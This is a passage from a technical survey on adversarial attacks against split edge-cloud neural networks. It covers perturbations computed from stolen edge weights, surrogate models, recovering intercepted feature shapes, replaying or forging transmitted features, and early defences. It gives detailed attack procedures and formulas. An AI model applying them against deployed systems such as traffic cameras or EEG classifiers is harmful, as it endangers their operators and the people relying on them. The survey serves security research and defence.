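The number of classes is another reason for caution. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog, a small change is often enough to cause an error. A system that only distinguishes cars, lorries and bicycles has fewer boundaries for the attacker to cross. Rossolini and colleagues attacked ten-class networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they had trained those networks to resist universal patterns, so the results don't isolate the effect of having fewer classes.

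The main experiments also leave out the compression that makes early cuts practical. They use exact features from a full-precision network, whereas a real device might store its weights as 8-bit integers and compress the features with a bottleneck encoder before sending them. Compression could help the defender by discarding the fine detail that shallow patterns depend on. It could also help the attacker, since a short code leaves less room for the photograph's own features to compete with the pattern. The encoder is on the device, so the attacker can account for it when computing the pattern, at least if they can backpropagate through it.

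The closest evidence on compressed weights comes from *TT-SEAL* (2026), which studies edge devices that store a network in tensor-train form, replacing large weight tables with products of smaller ones. It concludes that the compressed weights still reveal enough for an attacker to train a substitute model and transfer perturbations from it. Its attacker differs from the one considered here, however, because it could also query the complete model. Compressing weights is clearly no substitute for keeping them secret, but the study does not show how well a perturbation made from a compressed edge part would carry into hidden cloud layers.

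No one seems to have independently replicated the edge-only results as of December 2026. The follow-up by Rossolini, Brau and colleagues comes from the same group and concerns an attacker who intercepts features but doesn't have the edge weights. There also appears to be no published test of edge-only attacks on object detectors, even though traffic cameras must both locate and classify vehicles. A detector makes many predictions per image, and its cloud part often receives features from several depths, so a perturbation in the early layers could reach it by more than one route.

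The same gap seems to exist for split language models and for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models divided between device and cloud, but they did so by altering the image data in transit. Text poses a different problem for an edge-only attacker because words are discrete, so the attacker can't add a small amount such as 10/255 to them, as they could to pixel values.

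## Building a stand-in for the hidden layers

An attacker can also try to replace the cloud part with a substitute. The simplest way is to keep the stolen layers as they are, attach a new network g_cloud to them, and train only g_cloud to label images. The gradient for the perturbation then becomes

∇_δ L ≈ J_edgeᵀ · ∇_h L(g_cloud(h), y).

J_edge is still exact, so only the other factor has to be guessed. The small classifiers in the targeted edge-only attack are minimal stand-ins, since each one separates a single class from everything else. A fuller stand-in requires labelled images of many classes and a class list that resembles the real one.

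There appears to be no published test of exactly this attack on a split image classifier, but related attacks give some idea of how well it might work. Feature distillation targets a split network, but its attacker lacks the edge weights. Most of the other evidence comes from attacks on public encoders, which are trained networks that turn inputs into features for other people to build on. A company downloads an encoder, adds its own classifier and keeps the result private, so an attacker has the public layers but not the private ones. The closest split system has the whole backbone on the device (edge depth 4/4), so these results are weak evidence about shallow cuts.

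### Recovering the shape of intercepted features

In feature distillation, the attacker reads the features on the link but has neither half of the network. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues give an example in which a company offers a split network as a service. A customer legitimately receives the features for their own images and wants to attack other customers. This attacker can pair each image with its features but does not know the architecture or the split point.

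The features also arrive as one long list of d numbers, without their original shape of C channels, H rows and W columns. The attacker needs that shape to train a network that outputs similar features. It is recoverable because neighbouring positions in a picture tend to have similar features, so numbers from the same row of a feature map rise and fall together from one image to the next. The attacker sends N images through the system, stacks the N lists as the rows of a matrix X, and computes their covariance,

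S = (1/N)(X − X̄)ᵀ(X − X̄),

where every row of X̄ is the average list. The entry in row i and column j is large when the i-th and j-th numbers vary together, so square blocks of W by W entries appear along the diagonal. To measure the blocks automatically, the attacker averages each row of S to get μ_i, then compares this list of averages with a copy of itself shifted by k places:

R(k) = Σ_i μ_i μ_{i+k}.

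The position of the highest peak away from k = 0 gives the width W. Convolutional networks usually preserve the proportions of the input image, so the height H follows from W and those proportions. The number of channels is then C = d/(H·W), where d is the length of the list. For example, if square images produce lists of 8,192 numbers and the peak is at k = 16, the features have 16 rows, 16 columns and 32 channels.

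The method found the right width for every network and split point tested when it used 512 lists, but the peaks became noisy with only a few. The full matrix has d² entries, or about 640 billion for ResNet50's features at edge depth 1/4. But the blocks repeat along the diagonal, so a small corner of the matrix should be enough.

An attacker who holds the edge weights can skip this step, because running the device's layers on any image shows the shape directly.

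### Training the surrogate

The attacker starts from a known architecture, VGG16 in these experiments, and cuts it at some layer. Its features there will rarely have the same shape as the target's, so the attacker inserts two adapters. One changes the number of channels with a 1 by 1 convolution and resizes the feature map to match the target's. The other converts the result back into the shape that VGG16's remaining layers expect. Training then adjusts the surrogate to minimise

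α · ‖f_edge(x) − g_edge(x)‖₂² + β · L_out(x),

where g_edge is the surrogate up to the point where its features should match the target's. L_out depends on what the attacker can see. If the target returns a score for every class, L_out measures how far the surrogate's scores are from those scores. If the target returns only a label, the surrogate learns to predict that label. If the target returns nothing, the surrogate learns from the true labels of the attacker's own images, which is the only version that works without feedback.

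Rossolini, Brau and colleagues set the weights α and β to 0.5 each. When they varied the balance, equal weights gave the strongest attacks overall. Weighting either the features or the outputs too heavily made the perturbations transfer less well.

For the main tests, they trained the surrogate on 5,000 images, half of the CIFAR-10 test set, and attacked the other half. Using only the surrogate, they computed a separate perturbation for each image with PGD (projected gradient descent), the step-and-clip method described earlier. With a budget of 8/255, 96% of these attacks also succeeded against the target, compared with 61% when the surrogate was trained without the features.

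Some of the surrogates were also trained on the target's outputs, which an edge-only attacker never sees. The features raised the success rate of surrogates trained only on true labels by 27% at the same budget. The largest gain was 51%, against ResNet56.

The features helped less on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the surrogates learned from the target's scores both with and without the features. With a budget of 8/255 and a cut after the third block, the features raised the success rate against VGG16 from 69% to 94%. With a cut after the first block, they made almost no difference against MobileNetV2 (74% without, 73% with). Features from a shallow cut contain less information about the rest of the network, and they also gave the edge-only attacker little control over the answer.

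Attacks transferred best when the surrogate and the target were split at similar depths. When the target's split was deep and the surrogate's very shallow, matching the features did more harm than good. An attacker who does not know the target's split point can train several surrogates on the same intercepted features and keep the one that labels clean images most accurately, since more accurate surrogates tended to produce attacks that transferred better. This selection requires only labelled images, so an attacker without feedback can use it.

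### Results that depend on queries

Other experiments in the same study let the attacker query the target during the attack. One such attack, GFCS, uses the surrogate's gradients to choose which changes to try and the target's scores to decide which to keep. With at most 100 queries per image and a limit of 1.0 on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the features raised GFCS's success rate against ResNet56 from 69.6% to 96.7%. Successful attacks needed about 11 queries on average with the features and 25 without them. These results apply to devices that receive predictions and to services that an attacker can query, but not to the edge-only setting.

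Seeing this network's features would have helped someone train a stand-in more than seeing its full scores. With a tighter limit of 0.5, GFCS succeeded 82.6% of the time using a surrogate trained on the features and true labels, but only 43.5% of the time using one trained on the target's full scores without its features.

That is encouraging for an attacker with a stolen device. Distillation only approximates the early layers, whereas this attacker has them exactly and can use all the available training data to fit the later ones. The main obstacle is the data. The surrogates were trained on 5,000 labelled images of the same kind as the target's, about five times as many as the targeted edge-only attack used. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes and tiny images, and Rossolini, Brau and colleagues leave networks trained on large collections to future work.

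### Class averages as a stand-in

An attacker with very few labelled examples may do better not to train a network. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) studies encoders for EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The attacker has a public EEG encoder and 20 labelled recordings, or trials, of each class. The victim is a private classifier built on that encoder, and the attacker can't query it. The classifier's tasks include identifying which movement a person is imagining and detecting epileptic seizures.

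The stand-in consists of one prototype per class, the average of that class's features. Let z(x) be the features of trial x after a rescaling explained below, and p_c the average of z over the 20 trials of class c. The score for class c is the cosine similarity

s_c(x) = cos(z(x), p_c),

and the attacker raises the loss

L(x, y) = −log( exp(s_y(x)) / Σ_c exp(s_c(x)) ).

Raising the loss moves the features away from the prototype of the true class y and towards the others. The main experiments take a single step of size ε = 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign. Each input channel is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so the largest change is a tenth of a standard deviation.

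The rescaling is necessary because EEG features vary a good deal within a class, from person to person and from session to session. If one direction in feature space varies widely for reasons unrelated to the class, it can dominate the cosine. Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation within the classes. But with so few trials, some directions will appear to vary little just by chance, and whitening would exaggerate them. Cong and colleagues therefore shrink each variance towards the average before dividing:

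λ̃_j = (1 − ρ) · λ_j + ρ · λ̄, with ρ = 0.4.

Suppose two directions have variances of 9 and 1. Ordinary whitening enlarges the second direction three times as much as the first. Shrinkage moves both variances toward their average of 5, to 7.4 and 2.6, which reduces that ratio to about 1.7. In tests on imagined movements, whitening with shrinkage gave the strongest attack on all three general-purpose encoders, while ordinary whitening made the attack on one of them weaker than it was with no whitening.

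The results below are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight, averaged over 36 combinations of task, encoder, victim type and test procedure. The feature-shift attack is an existing method that pushes features away from their clean values without reference to any class.

| Victim | Points lost to SW-ProxyCE | Points lost to the feature-shift attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen, only the classifier trained | 31.78 | 6.9 |
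| Whole network fine-tuned | 14.02 | 5.0 |
| All 36 combinations | 22.90 | 5.93 |

Before the attacks, the victim models' balanced accuracy averaged 60.40%. The feature-shift attack is similar to CosUAP-Edge, which did far more damage to ImageNet classifiers. One likely reason is that these EEG tasks have only two to four classes, while ImageNet has 1,000.

SW-ProxyCE also has an advantage over the feature-shift attack because it uses the true label of every trial it attacks. An attacker who alters live recordings would have to guess those labels, perhaps from the nearest prototype. SW-ProxyCE also computes a new perturbation for each trial and requires the attacker to know the victim's full list of classes. The edge-only threat model includes none of these capabilities.

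The attack is stronger with more labelled trials. On imagined movements, the victims lost an average of 20.06 points with 20 trials per class and 30.31 with 100. Even with one trial per class, the victims lost between 2.41 and 19.25 points. The trials don't have to come from the same equipment. With 74 per class from a single person in a different collection, the victims lost an average of 16.70 points.

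The targeted edge-only attack trains a classifier on labelled examples, so the most useful comparison for an edge-only attacker is between prototypes and a classifier trained on the same labelled trials. On the frozen version of the encoder CBraMod, the trained classifier lowered the victim's score by 4.26 points, plain prototypes by 23.73 and prototypes with shrinkage by 31.92. Prototypes did better on all three encoders, though the differences were smaller on the others. An attacker with 50 pictures of a tench could try replacing the trained classifier with prototypes on a camera's features, although averages may separate classes poorly if the network is split after only a few layers.

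### Attacks that need no knowledge of the task

Some attackers do not know what the hidden part does, so they can't collect labelled examples for it. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvEncoder, which uses a public image encoder to make a single pattern for all images. A small network generates the pattern, and training pushes each image's perturbed features away from its clean ones, relative to the features of other images. Another term in the training loss rewards changes to fine detail, and edge-only patterns from shallow layers also consist of such changes.

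With perturbations limited to 10/255, the average success rate on 14 encoders trained on ImageNet ranged from 67% to 83%. When the hidden classifier recognised traffic signs and the attacker had only CIFAR-10 pictures, the rate was between 64% and 82%. The patterns also disrupted image search, which has no classifier. This is fairly direct evidence that a feature-based pattern can do damage even when an attacker with a stolen backbone doesn't know what the server does with its output.

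An earlier method, the low-level layer lifting attack of 2022, raises the activations of an encoder's early layers, which usually change least when someone adapts the encoder to a new task. This objective does not depend on the final features, so an edge-only attacker could compute it at a shallow cut. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues on a ten-class task, the resulting patterns were usually weaker than AdvEncoder's. The best of the attack's three versions succeeded 31% to 54% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 53% to 62% for AdvEncoder.

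*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tests an even simpler attack. Like CosUAP-Edge, it lowers the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features, but it does so only at the end of the backbone and computes a separate perturbation for each image.

Across 352 models and about 20,000 pairs of proxy and target, the backbone attack beat attacks on almost all the proxies, which were complete classifiers built from the same backbone. It also beat a black-box attack, but that attack had only ten queries per image, so the comparison is not demanding.

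This seems to contradict the EEG results, where knowledge of the task helped a lot. The difference may be due to how well the stand-in matched the task. SW-ProxyCE always used examples of the victim's own classes, whereas many of the proxies had learned a different set of classes or followed a different training procedure. Using a poorly matched stand-in for the hidden layers can apparently be worse than using none, which is a serious risk for an attacker who has no way to check the match.

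### Matching the features of one picture

A targeted attack can also do without a class list. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, choose a single "threat image" x_t and make the encoder's features for every other image resemble the features of x_t. If they match closely enough, any classifier built on the encoder has to give both images the same answer. A generator network produces the perturbation for each image, and training minimises

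2 · ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_t)‖₂ + ‖δ‖₂,

where E is the encoder and the second term keeps the change small. The attacker needs no labels and only one picture of the target.

The average success rate over ten encoders ranged from 60.83% to practically 100%, depending on which images the attacker and the victim used. Lei and colleagues don't give a numerical perturbation budget, so a fair comparison with results at 10/255 or 16/255 isn't possible.

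Their attack depends on tailoring the perturbation to each image. Optimising a single shared pattern instead cut the average success rate from almost 100% to 34.94% on CIFAR-10, 76.08% on STL10 and 9.13% on a set of animal pictures. An edge-only attacker who wants to use the same pattern on every frame would face the same difficulty.

The method should also work much less well at a shallow cut. Early features retain most of the image's detail, so an attacker would have to change nearly the whole image to match another image's features. By the end of the backbone, the network has discarded much of that detail, and many different inputs can produce similar features.

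### What survives retraining

If the operator retrains only the cloud part after an attacker has stolen the edge weights, the stolen weights still match those on the devices, and the closest comparison is with the frozen encoders. If the operator retrains the whole network and updates the devices, the stolen weights only approximate the new ones, as a public encoder's weights approximate those of a company's fine-tuned version.

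Freezing the encoder leaves the victim highly vulnerable in all of these studies, even though the attacker never sees the new classifier. Fine-tuning gives less consistent results. It cut the average damage from SW-ProxyCE by more than half, from 31.78 to 14.02 points, but reduced the feature-shift attack's much smaller effect by only about a quarter. Fine-tuning seems to have undermined what the attacker had inferred about the task more than it reduced the general weakness of the features.

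Arakelyan and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. Training all the target's weights made the proxy attacks much less effective. They report that the backbone attack, however, worked regardless of how the target had been trained. AdvEncoder also remained effective after Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned one family of encoders.

Fine-tuning hardly weakened the targeted attack by Lei and colleagues. On the six encoders that they fine-tuned for STL10, the attack's average success rate was 97.2%, compared with 99.9% when the same encoders were frozen. The lowest single result was 70.65%, for the encoder ReSSL when the attacker had only CIFAR-10 pictures. Lei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes an encoder little because its weights have already nearly converged. The choice of task probably also helped the attack, since STL10 contains much the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10,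 on which the encoders had been trained. The six do not include the two encoders that had resisted the attack best on STL10 when frozen.

In the EEG study, fine-tuning gave no protection to victims built on MIRepNet, an encoder made specifically for imagined movements. They lost 44 to 48 points when the encoder was frozen and 49 to 60 when it was fine-tuned. An encoder trained for nearly the same task as the victim may need little adjustment, so the attacker's copy stays accurate. The same could be true of a camera network that its operator retrains on a few more months of street scenes, though nobody seems to have tested this on a split system.

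### Whether the exact edge weights matter

If attacks survive fine-tuning, the attacker might not need the edge device's actual weights. Early layers of different networks often detect similar edges and textures, so the attacker could use those of a public network instead of opening a camera to extract its weights.

Lei and colleagues tested something close to this at the end of the backbone. They trained each generator on one encoder and used it against eight others with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. Each generator succeeded every time against its own encoder. Its average success rate against the others was between 56% and 81%, depending on which encoder it was trained on. Individual results ranged from 3.61% to 99.87%, so similar layers can be almost as good as the real ones or nearly useless.

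Arakelyan and colleagues compared an attacker who has only the original backbone with one who knows everything about the target's training except its final weights. The backbone attack was at least as effective on average. But the second attacker's proxies started from the same backbone, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker without the backbone would have done.

Rough copies of the early layers may also be enough for an attack. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker only a few test images and no access to the target. The attacker trained a network on those images and attacked its shallow layers, which resembled the target's more closely than its deep layers did. The attack worked nearly as well as one using a network trained on the full dataset. The study tested undivided networks, so it again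 applies to split ones only by analogy.

In *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) study split learning, in which several machines train a network together. Their attacker is an untrusted server that holds only the middle layers. It trains a shadow model, or surrogate, on a few unlabelled images to make up for the layers it lacks, and the resulting attacks were highly effective. A stolen camera would instead give the attacker the first layers and none of the later ones.

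For causing errors, the main benefit of having the real edge weights is probably reliability. The ImageNet comparison with ready-made surrogates doesn't settle this, because those surrogates were complete networks attacked at their outputs. A more direct test would compute CosUAP-Edge on the first quarter of a separately trained ResNet50 and apply the pattern to the target. If that pattern worked nearly as well as one computed from the real edge weights, keeping those weights secret would do little to prevent untargeted attacks.

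## Altering the features the device sends

Someone who controls the device or the link can leave the image alone and change the features on their way to the server. The server then computes

f_cloud(f_edge(x) + δ),

where δ now has the shape of the features instead of the image. To change the image, the attacker needed the product J_edgeᵀ · ∇_h L. To change the features, the attacker needs only ∇_h L, the factor that the cloud part hides, so the stolen edge weights no longer supply half of the gradient. They still let the attacker compute genuine features for any picture, which is enough for the simplest attack.

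In some systems, the attacker can also compute the loss gradient ∇_h L from what the device stores. *AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy, 2025) describes devices that store the entire network because the split point changes at run time. An attacker who compromises such a device can run a white-box attack on either pixels or features. In other systems, the attacker must estimate the gradient from the server's predictions, use a surrogate for the cloud part, or use an attack that needs no gradient.

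### What limits a change to the features

People may look at an image but not at its features. Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 255, whereas Zhang, Abdi and colleagues point out that features have no explicit bounds beyond those of the computer's number format. Some splits do limit feature values in practice. For example, a ReLU's output is never negative, and an 8-bit code has only 256 possible values.

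The attacker can also send features that no image would produce. At edge depth 1/4, ResNet50 has more than five times as many features as pixel values, so real images produce only a small fraction of the possible feature arrays. The attacker can also reproduce the effect of any pixel perturbation δ_x by adding f_edge(x + δ_x) − f_edge(x) to the features, so without a limit on the size of the change, altering the features is at least as powerful as altering the image. Such a limit makes sense mainly as a stand-in for a server-side check that would detect large changes.

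Unlike adding a pattern to a picture, altering the features requires the attacker to have code running on the device or access to the link for every transmission.

### Sending the features of another picture

The attacker can discard f_edge(x) and send f_edge(x′), the features of another picture x′. The server then computes f_cloud(f_edge(x′)) = f(x′), the network's ordinary answer for x′. This works at any split point and requires no knowledge of the cloud part. To get the answer "brain coral" from ResNet50, the attacker sends the features of a photograph of brain coral and succeeds as often as the network recognises such photographs. An image perturbation computed from the first quarter of the same network produced that answer for only 0.14% of images.

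A compromised device could send features saved from an earlier image, much like replaying old footage. This follows from the definition of split inference, but there appears to be no published test of it on a split image classifier. A server that compares successive frames might notice the jump, so an attacker could try replacing only some of the features. At depth 1/4 of ResNet50, each feature depends on a patch of 35 by 35 pixels. Copying the features of empty road over those of a lorry should therefore have nearly the same effect as pasting empty road into the picture, though this is also untested.

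The experiments closest to this setting come from vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different facts about the same people. Each organisation runs its own network on its data and sends the resulting features to a server, which combines them into one prediction. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a replay attack in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*. One dishonest organisation stores the features of samples that the system confidently assigns to the class the attacker wants, then sends them in place of the true features.

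When the dishonest member held half of each CIFAR-10 picture, replay produced the desired class about 30% of the time. Features built by querying the system raised this to nearly 60%. The dishonest member sent only 16 numbers per sample, so 300 iterations were enough to adjust each of them several times. The same search would be far slower on the 100,352 features at the end of ResNet50's backbone. Replay should work much better in split inference, though, because the device supplies all the features and there is no honest member's half of the picture to make the correct class more likely.

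*HASSLE* (2025) describes an attack that starts from the features of a target-class sample and refines them with gradients that the server returns during training. The server stops returning these gradients once training ends.

Attackers can also do damage without any recorded features. Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan (2020), in *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?*, studied networks split across several small devices, with one malicious device in the middle. The attacker knew only the weights of one layer and the features entering and leaving it, and altered those weights, which changed the features the device passed on.

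Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a number between 0.6 and 1.4 had little effect. The eight-layer classifier AlexNet kept at least 84.8% accuracy, whichever layer was scaled. Replacing the weights with random ones of the same mean and spread cut accuracy to 16% or less at every layer. Reversing the sign of every weight reduced accuracy to 36.8% at the first layer and to zero at the last. An attacker who can corrupt a layer can therefore cause errors easily, but controlling which answer the model gives and avoiding detection are harder.

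### Generating false features

AdVAR-DNN, the attack by Yousefi and colleagues, is designed to avoid detection. The server may raise an alarm when the network's confidence is low, so the false features are meant to cause confident wrong answers. The attacker intercepts features on the link but has no access to the weights, images or predictions, and does not know the split point.

The attacker records features over a long period. Features from different networks and layers form distinct clusters, which helps the attacker tell them apart even when they have the same shape. The attacker trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the recordings. A VAE has an encoder that compresses its input into a short code, here 32 numbers for 100,352 features, and a decoder that turns a code back into features. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a code between those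 of two recordings should also decode into plausible features.

To attack, the attacker encodes the true features as z_o and a recorded sample as z_t, mixes the two codes, and sends the decoded result:

z_α = (1 − α) · z_o + α · z_t.

The server receives an imperfect copy of the true features at α = 0 and of the recorded features at α = 1. The test networks classified images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. This table gives their accuracy at the shallowest and deepest splits tested.

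| Network and layer | No attack | Copy of the true features (α = 0) | Copy of the recorded features (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 77.97% | 13% | 3% |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 77.97% | 41% | 0% |
| VGG19, layer 12 | 82.2% | 19% | 1% |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 82.2% | 78% | 0% |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 69.4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet, layer 63 | 69.4% | 7.84% | 1% |

Much of the damage comes from the VAE copying the features poorly, which on MobileNet ruins them before the attacker tries to change them. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026), which proposes a detector for altered features, includes this damage in the success rates it reports for the same attack. For MobileNet at layer 20, it reports a success rate of 97.12% with the attack strength set to zero.

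Simply replaying recorded genuine features would also achieve the results seen at full strength, without training a VAE. With 100 classes, a recorded sample picked at random belongs to the right class about 1% of the time, so accuracy would fall to about 1%. If the full-strength attack has the same effect as replay, it is hard to explain why accuracy at layer 16 of VGG19 was still 42.45%.

The VAE is more useful at intermediate strengths. At layer 20 of VGG19, copying alone reduces accuracy by about 5% of its original value. At α = 0.2, the success rate is 48.91% and the average confidence is 82.87%. The attacker can therefore cause many errors with features still mostly based on the true ones. Yousefi and colleagues compare two ways of mixing the codes, but they don't compare either with averaging the two sets of features directly, so the VAE's own contribution remains unclear.

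An attacker who intercepts the features can't easily choose which wrong answer the network gives, because the features don't form clear clusters by class. An attacker who holds the device has an advantage, since they can pick a picture of the class they want and compute its features.

### Small changes at different depths

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues studied small changes to the features, in work first posted in 2023. They ran ten attacks on VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152, each with and without a bottleneck. Four of the attacks use the gradient, three use the class scores and three use only the predicted label. An attacker who holds only the edge layers would need a surrogate for the cloud part to run any of them on the features.

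The test images were 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks classified correctly, and an attack succeeded if it caused a misclassification. The next table gives the success rates of PGD, the step-and-clip method, on the image and on the features after three of each network's five blocks.

| Network | ε | Image | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
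| VGG16 | 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152 | 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152 | 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

A budget of 0.003 is less than one level out of 255 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. At 0.015, or about four levels, only the last block still offers much protection. An attacker without the gradient does much worse when changing features than when changing the input. Square Attack, which uses only the class scores, succeeded on 98.8% of images at 0.015 when it changed VGG16's input, but on 22.1% when it changed the features after the first block.

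Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, also found shallow bottlenecks less robust than deep ones, especially on complex tasks. Yousefi and colleagues concluded instead that deeper layers are more vulnerable, but the studies measure different things. A VAE copies deep features better than early ones, so its forgeries are more convincing at deep layers. This can be true even if deep features need a larger numerical change before the model's answer changes.

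### The effect of a bottleneck

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues also varied the width of the bottleneck in ResNet152. With 12 channels, accuracy was only slightly lower than the original network's (77.47%, compared with 78.31%), and attacks on the features succeeded less often. Narrowing the bottleneck to three channels cut accuracy to 70.01%, and most of the attacks succeeded more often than with 12 channels.

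The exception was the MIM attack at a budget of 0.03, whose success rate fell from 79.5% with 12 channels to 75.0% with three. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues discounted the drop because it is less than five points, though they say results usually vary by 2% to 3% between runs.

They explain the pattern with a trade-off between the size of the features and the network's ability to generalise:

I(Y; T_adv) = I*(Y; T) − O(|T||Y| / √n).

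I(Y; T), the mutual information between the label Y and the features T, measures how much the features reveal about the label. T_adv is the attacked features, I* is the ideal value, |T| and |Y| are the numbers of distinct values that the features and labels can take, and n is the number of training samples. Reducing the number of possible feature values makes the subtracted term smaller, but compressing the features too much lowers I*.

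The subtracted term comes from a limit on the error in estimating mutual information from a finite sample. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues assume that an attack pushes the information down to that limit, but they do not derive this from what an attacker can do. The limit is also far too loose for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Ignoring the unknown constant, the limit exceeds all the information in the label once the features can take more than about eight distinct values.

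A simpler explanation uses the first-order rise in the loss, ε · Σ |g_i|. With fewer features, the sum has fewer terms, but if three channels have to carry the information that twelve did, each term is probably larger. A less accurate network also leaves more images close to a decision boundary.

Compressing the features without narrowing a layer protected against attacks much less. When the device only rounded the features or compressed them like a JPEG file, Triangle Attack, which uses only the predicted label, succeeded almost as often on the features as on the image.

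### Does theory show that deeper features are safer?

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues offer a proof that attacks on features are less effective than attacks on images. It rests on the data-processing inequality: if T is computed from X without any further use of Y, then T can't reveal more about Y than X does. So for a chain label → image → features,

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; T).

They define distortion as the information about the label that is lost between image and features, I(Y; X) − I(Y; T). Let X_adv be a perturbed image, T′ its features, and T_adv the features after a direct attack. Theorem 2 assumes that both attacks cause equal distortion:

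I(Y; X) − I(Y; T_adv) = I(Y; X_adv) − I(Y; T′).

A perturbed image reveals no more about the label than the clean one, so I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; X_adv). It follows that

I(Y; T′) ≤ I(Y; T_adv).

The directly attacked features therefore keep at least as much information. Applying the same steps to two successive layers gives Corollary 1, which states that deeper features are more robust.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption does nearly all the work. For the image attack, the distortion counts only what disappears after the image has been perturbed. For the feature attack, it counts everything lost since the clean image. Rearranging the equation gives

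I(Y; T_adv) − I(Y; T′) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X_adv),

so the advantage of the features is exactly the loss that the definition left out. If both losses ran from the clean image, equal distortion would mean equal remaining information, and neither attack would be stronger.

The experiments instead use an equal ε, which is a different condition. In the two-feature network from earlier, the image (0.55, 0.50) has features (1.2, 0.9). Changing the answer takes a shift of just over 0.025 in each pixel or just over 0.15 in each feature, so the features look six times as robust. If the device divides its features by 100 and the server multiplies them by 100 on arrival, every answer and the mutual information stay the same. But a shift of just over 0.0015 in each feature is then enough to change the answer, so the features look far less robust than the pixels.

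A comparison of layers at equal ε therefore depends partly on the scale of each layer's values. The success rates by depth hold for the networks tested, but they do not establish a general rule about depth.

The chain label → image → perturbed image also requires the perturbation to depend on the label only through the image, but an untargeted attacker uses the true label in the loss. Suppose some photographs are too blurred to tell cats from dogs, and an attacker who knows the labels brightens the cats and darkens the dogs. The perturbed photographs then contain more information about the label than the clean ones. This problem doesn't affect the main experiments, because they used only correctly classified images. For those, the attacker could take the label from the network's prediction, which depends on the image alone.

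Mutual information is also a poor measure of robustness. If a network labels every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, its accuracy is zero, but the mutual information between its predictions and the correct labels is as high as possible.

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues checked their theory on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a small network and five estimates of mutual information. With ε = 0.10, accuracy fell to 1.22% when they attacked the image and to 20.58% when they attacked the features. The estimates also fell, and were generally lower for the image attack. But at 1.22% accuracy, one estimate was still 1.51, and the maximum for ten equally common digits is 2.30 (assuming natural logarithms). The test also compared the attacks at equal ε, so it did not test the theorem's assumption.

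### Small changes without the cloud part

An attacker who lacks the cloud weights could compute δ on a surrogate model. The best evidence on this comes from vehicles that share features so that each can detect objects the others see. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), one vehicle sends altered features to another. An attacker with full knowledge of the receiver's network cut the receiver's detection score from 82.19 to 7.55 out of 100. When six vehicles shared features, the score fell only to 76.18 because the honest messages diluted the false one, but a split network has no other senders to dilute the attack.

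Perturbations computed on a surrogate with the same architecture and training data barely worked, leaving a score of 81.31. Two networks can perform the same task with quite different features. Even a different order of channels would make a perturbation computed on one network useless against the other. Training the surrogate to imitate intercepted features lowered the score to 72.45.

An attacker with the edge weights avoids this problem because they can train a stand-in for the cloud layers on the target's own features. They could then compute a change on the stand-in and add it directly to the features, though this too seems to be untested.

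Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, studied vehicles with different sensors and networks. Their attack, HetPoison, trains a generator on a surrogate in advance. The generator produces each perturbation in about 2 milliseconds, without labels, queries or gradients from the target. They set the budget for each feature in proportion to the size of the receiver's features, which makes ε more comparable between networks than a fixed number would be. Their main budget is generous because it allows changes about as large as the features themselves.

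Against a system called STAMP, a generator trained on a surrogate of the same type cut the detection score from 0.899 to 0.063. One trained on a different system, HEAL, cut it to 0.072. The attack lowered the score just slightly, from 0.876 to 0.855, against CodeFilling, where vehicles send only the index numbers of entries in a shared list of feature vectors.

A generator trained specifically for CodeFilling reached 0.709, while the best gradient search on individual frames reached only 0.800, even with full access to the receiver's network. Standard attacks can therefore make compressed features look safer than they are. The bottlenecks that Zhang, Abdi and colleagues tested may also be less safe than they appeared, particularly where the tests relied on Square Attack and Triangle Attack. Both search only a small part of the space of possible changes, which the researchers give as the reason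 for the attacks' low success on features.

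## Defences on the device, on the link and in the cloud

An attacker can alter either the input image or the features that the device sends. Many defences address only one of these attacks, so it matters which attack researchers tested them against.

### Training the network on perturbed images

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within a budget. For universal patterns, the goal is to

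minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

Training alternates between improving the attack pattern and adjusting the weights to resist it. This slows training, but the finished network is no larger and runs at the same speed.

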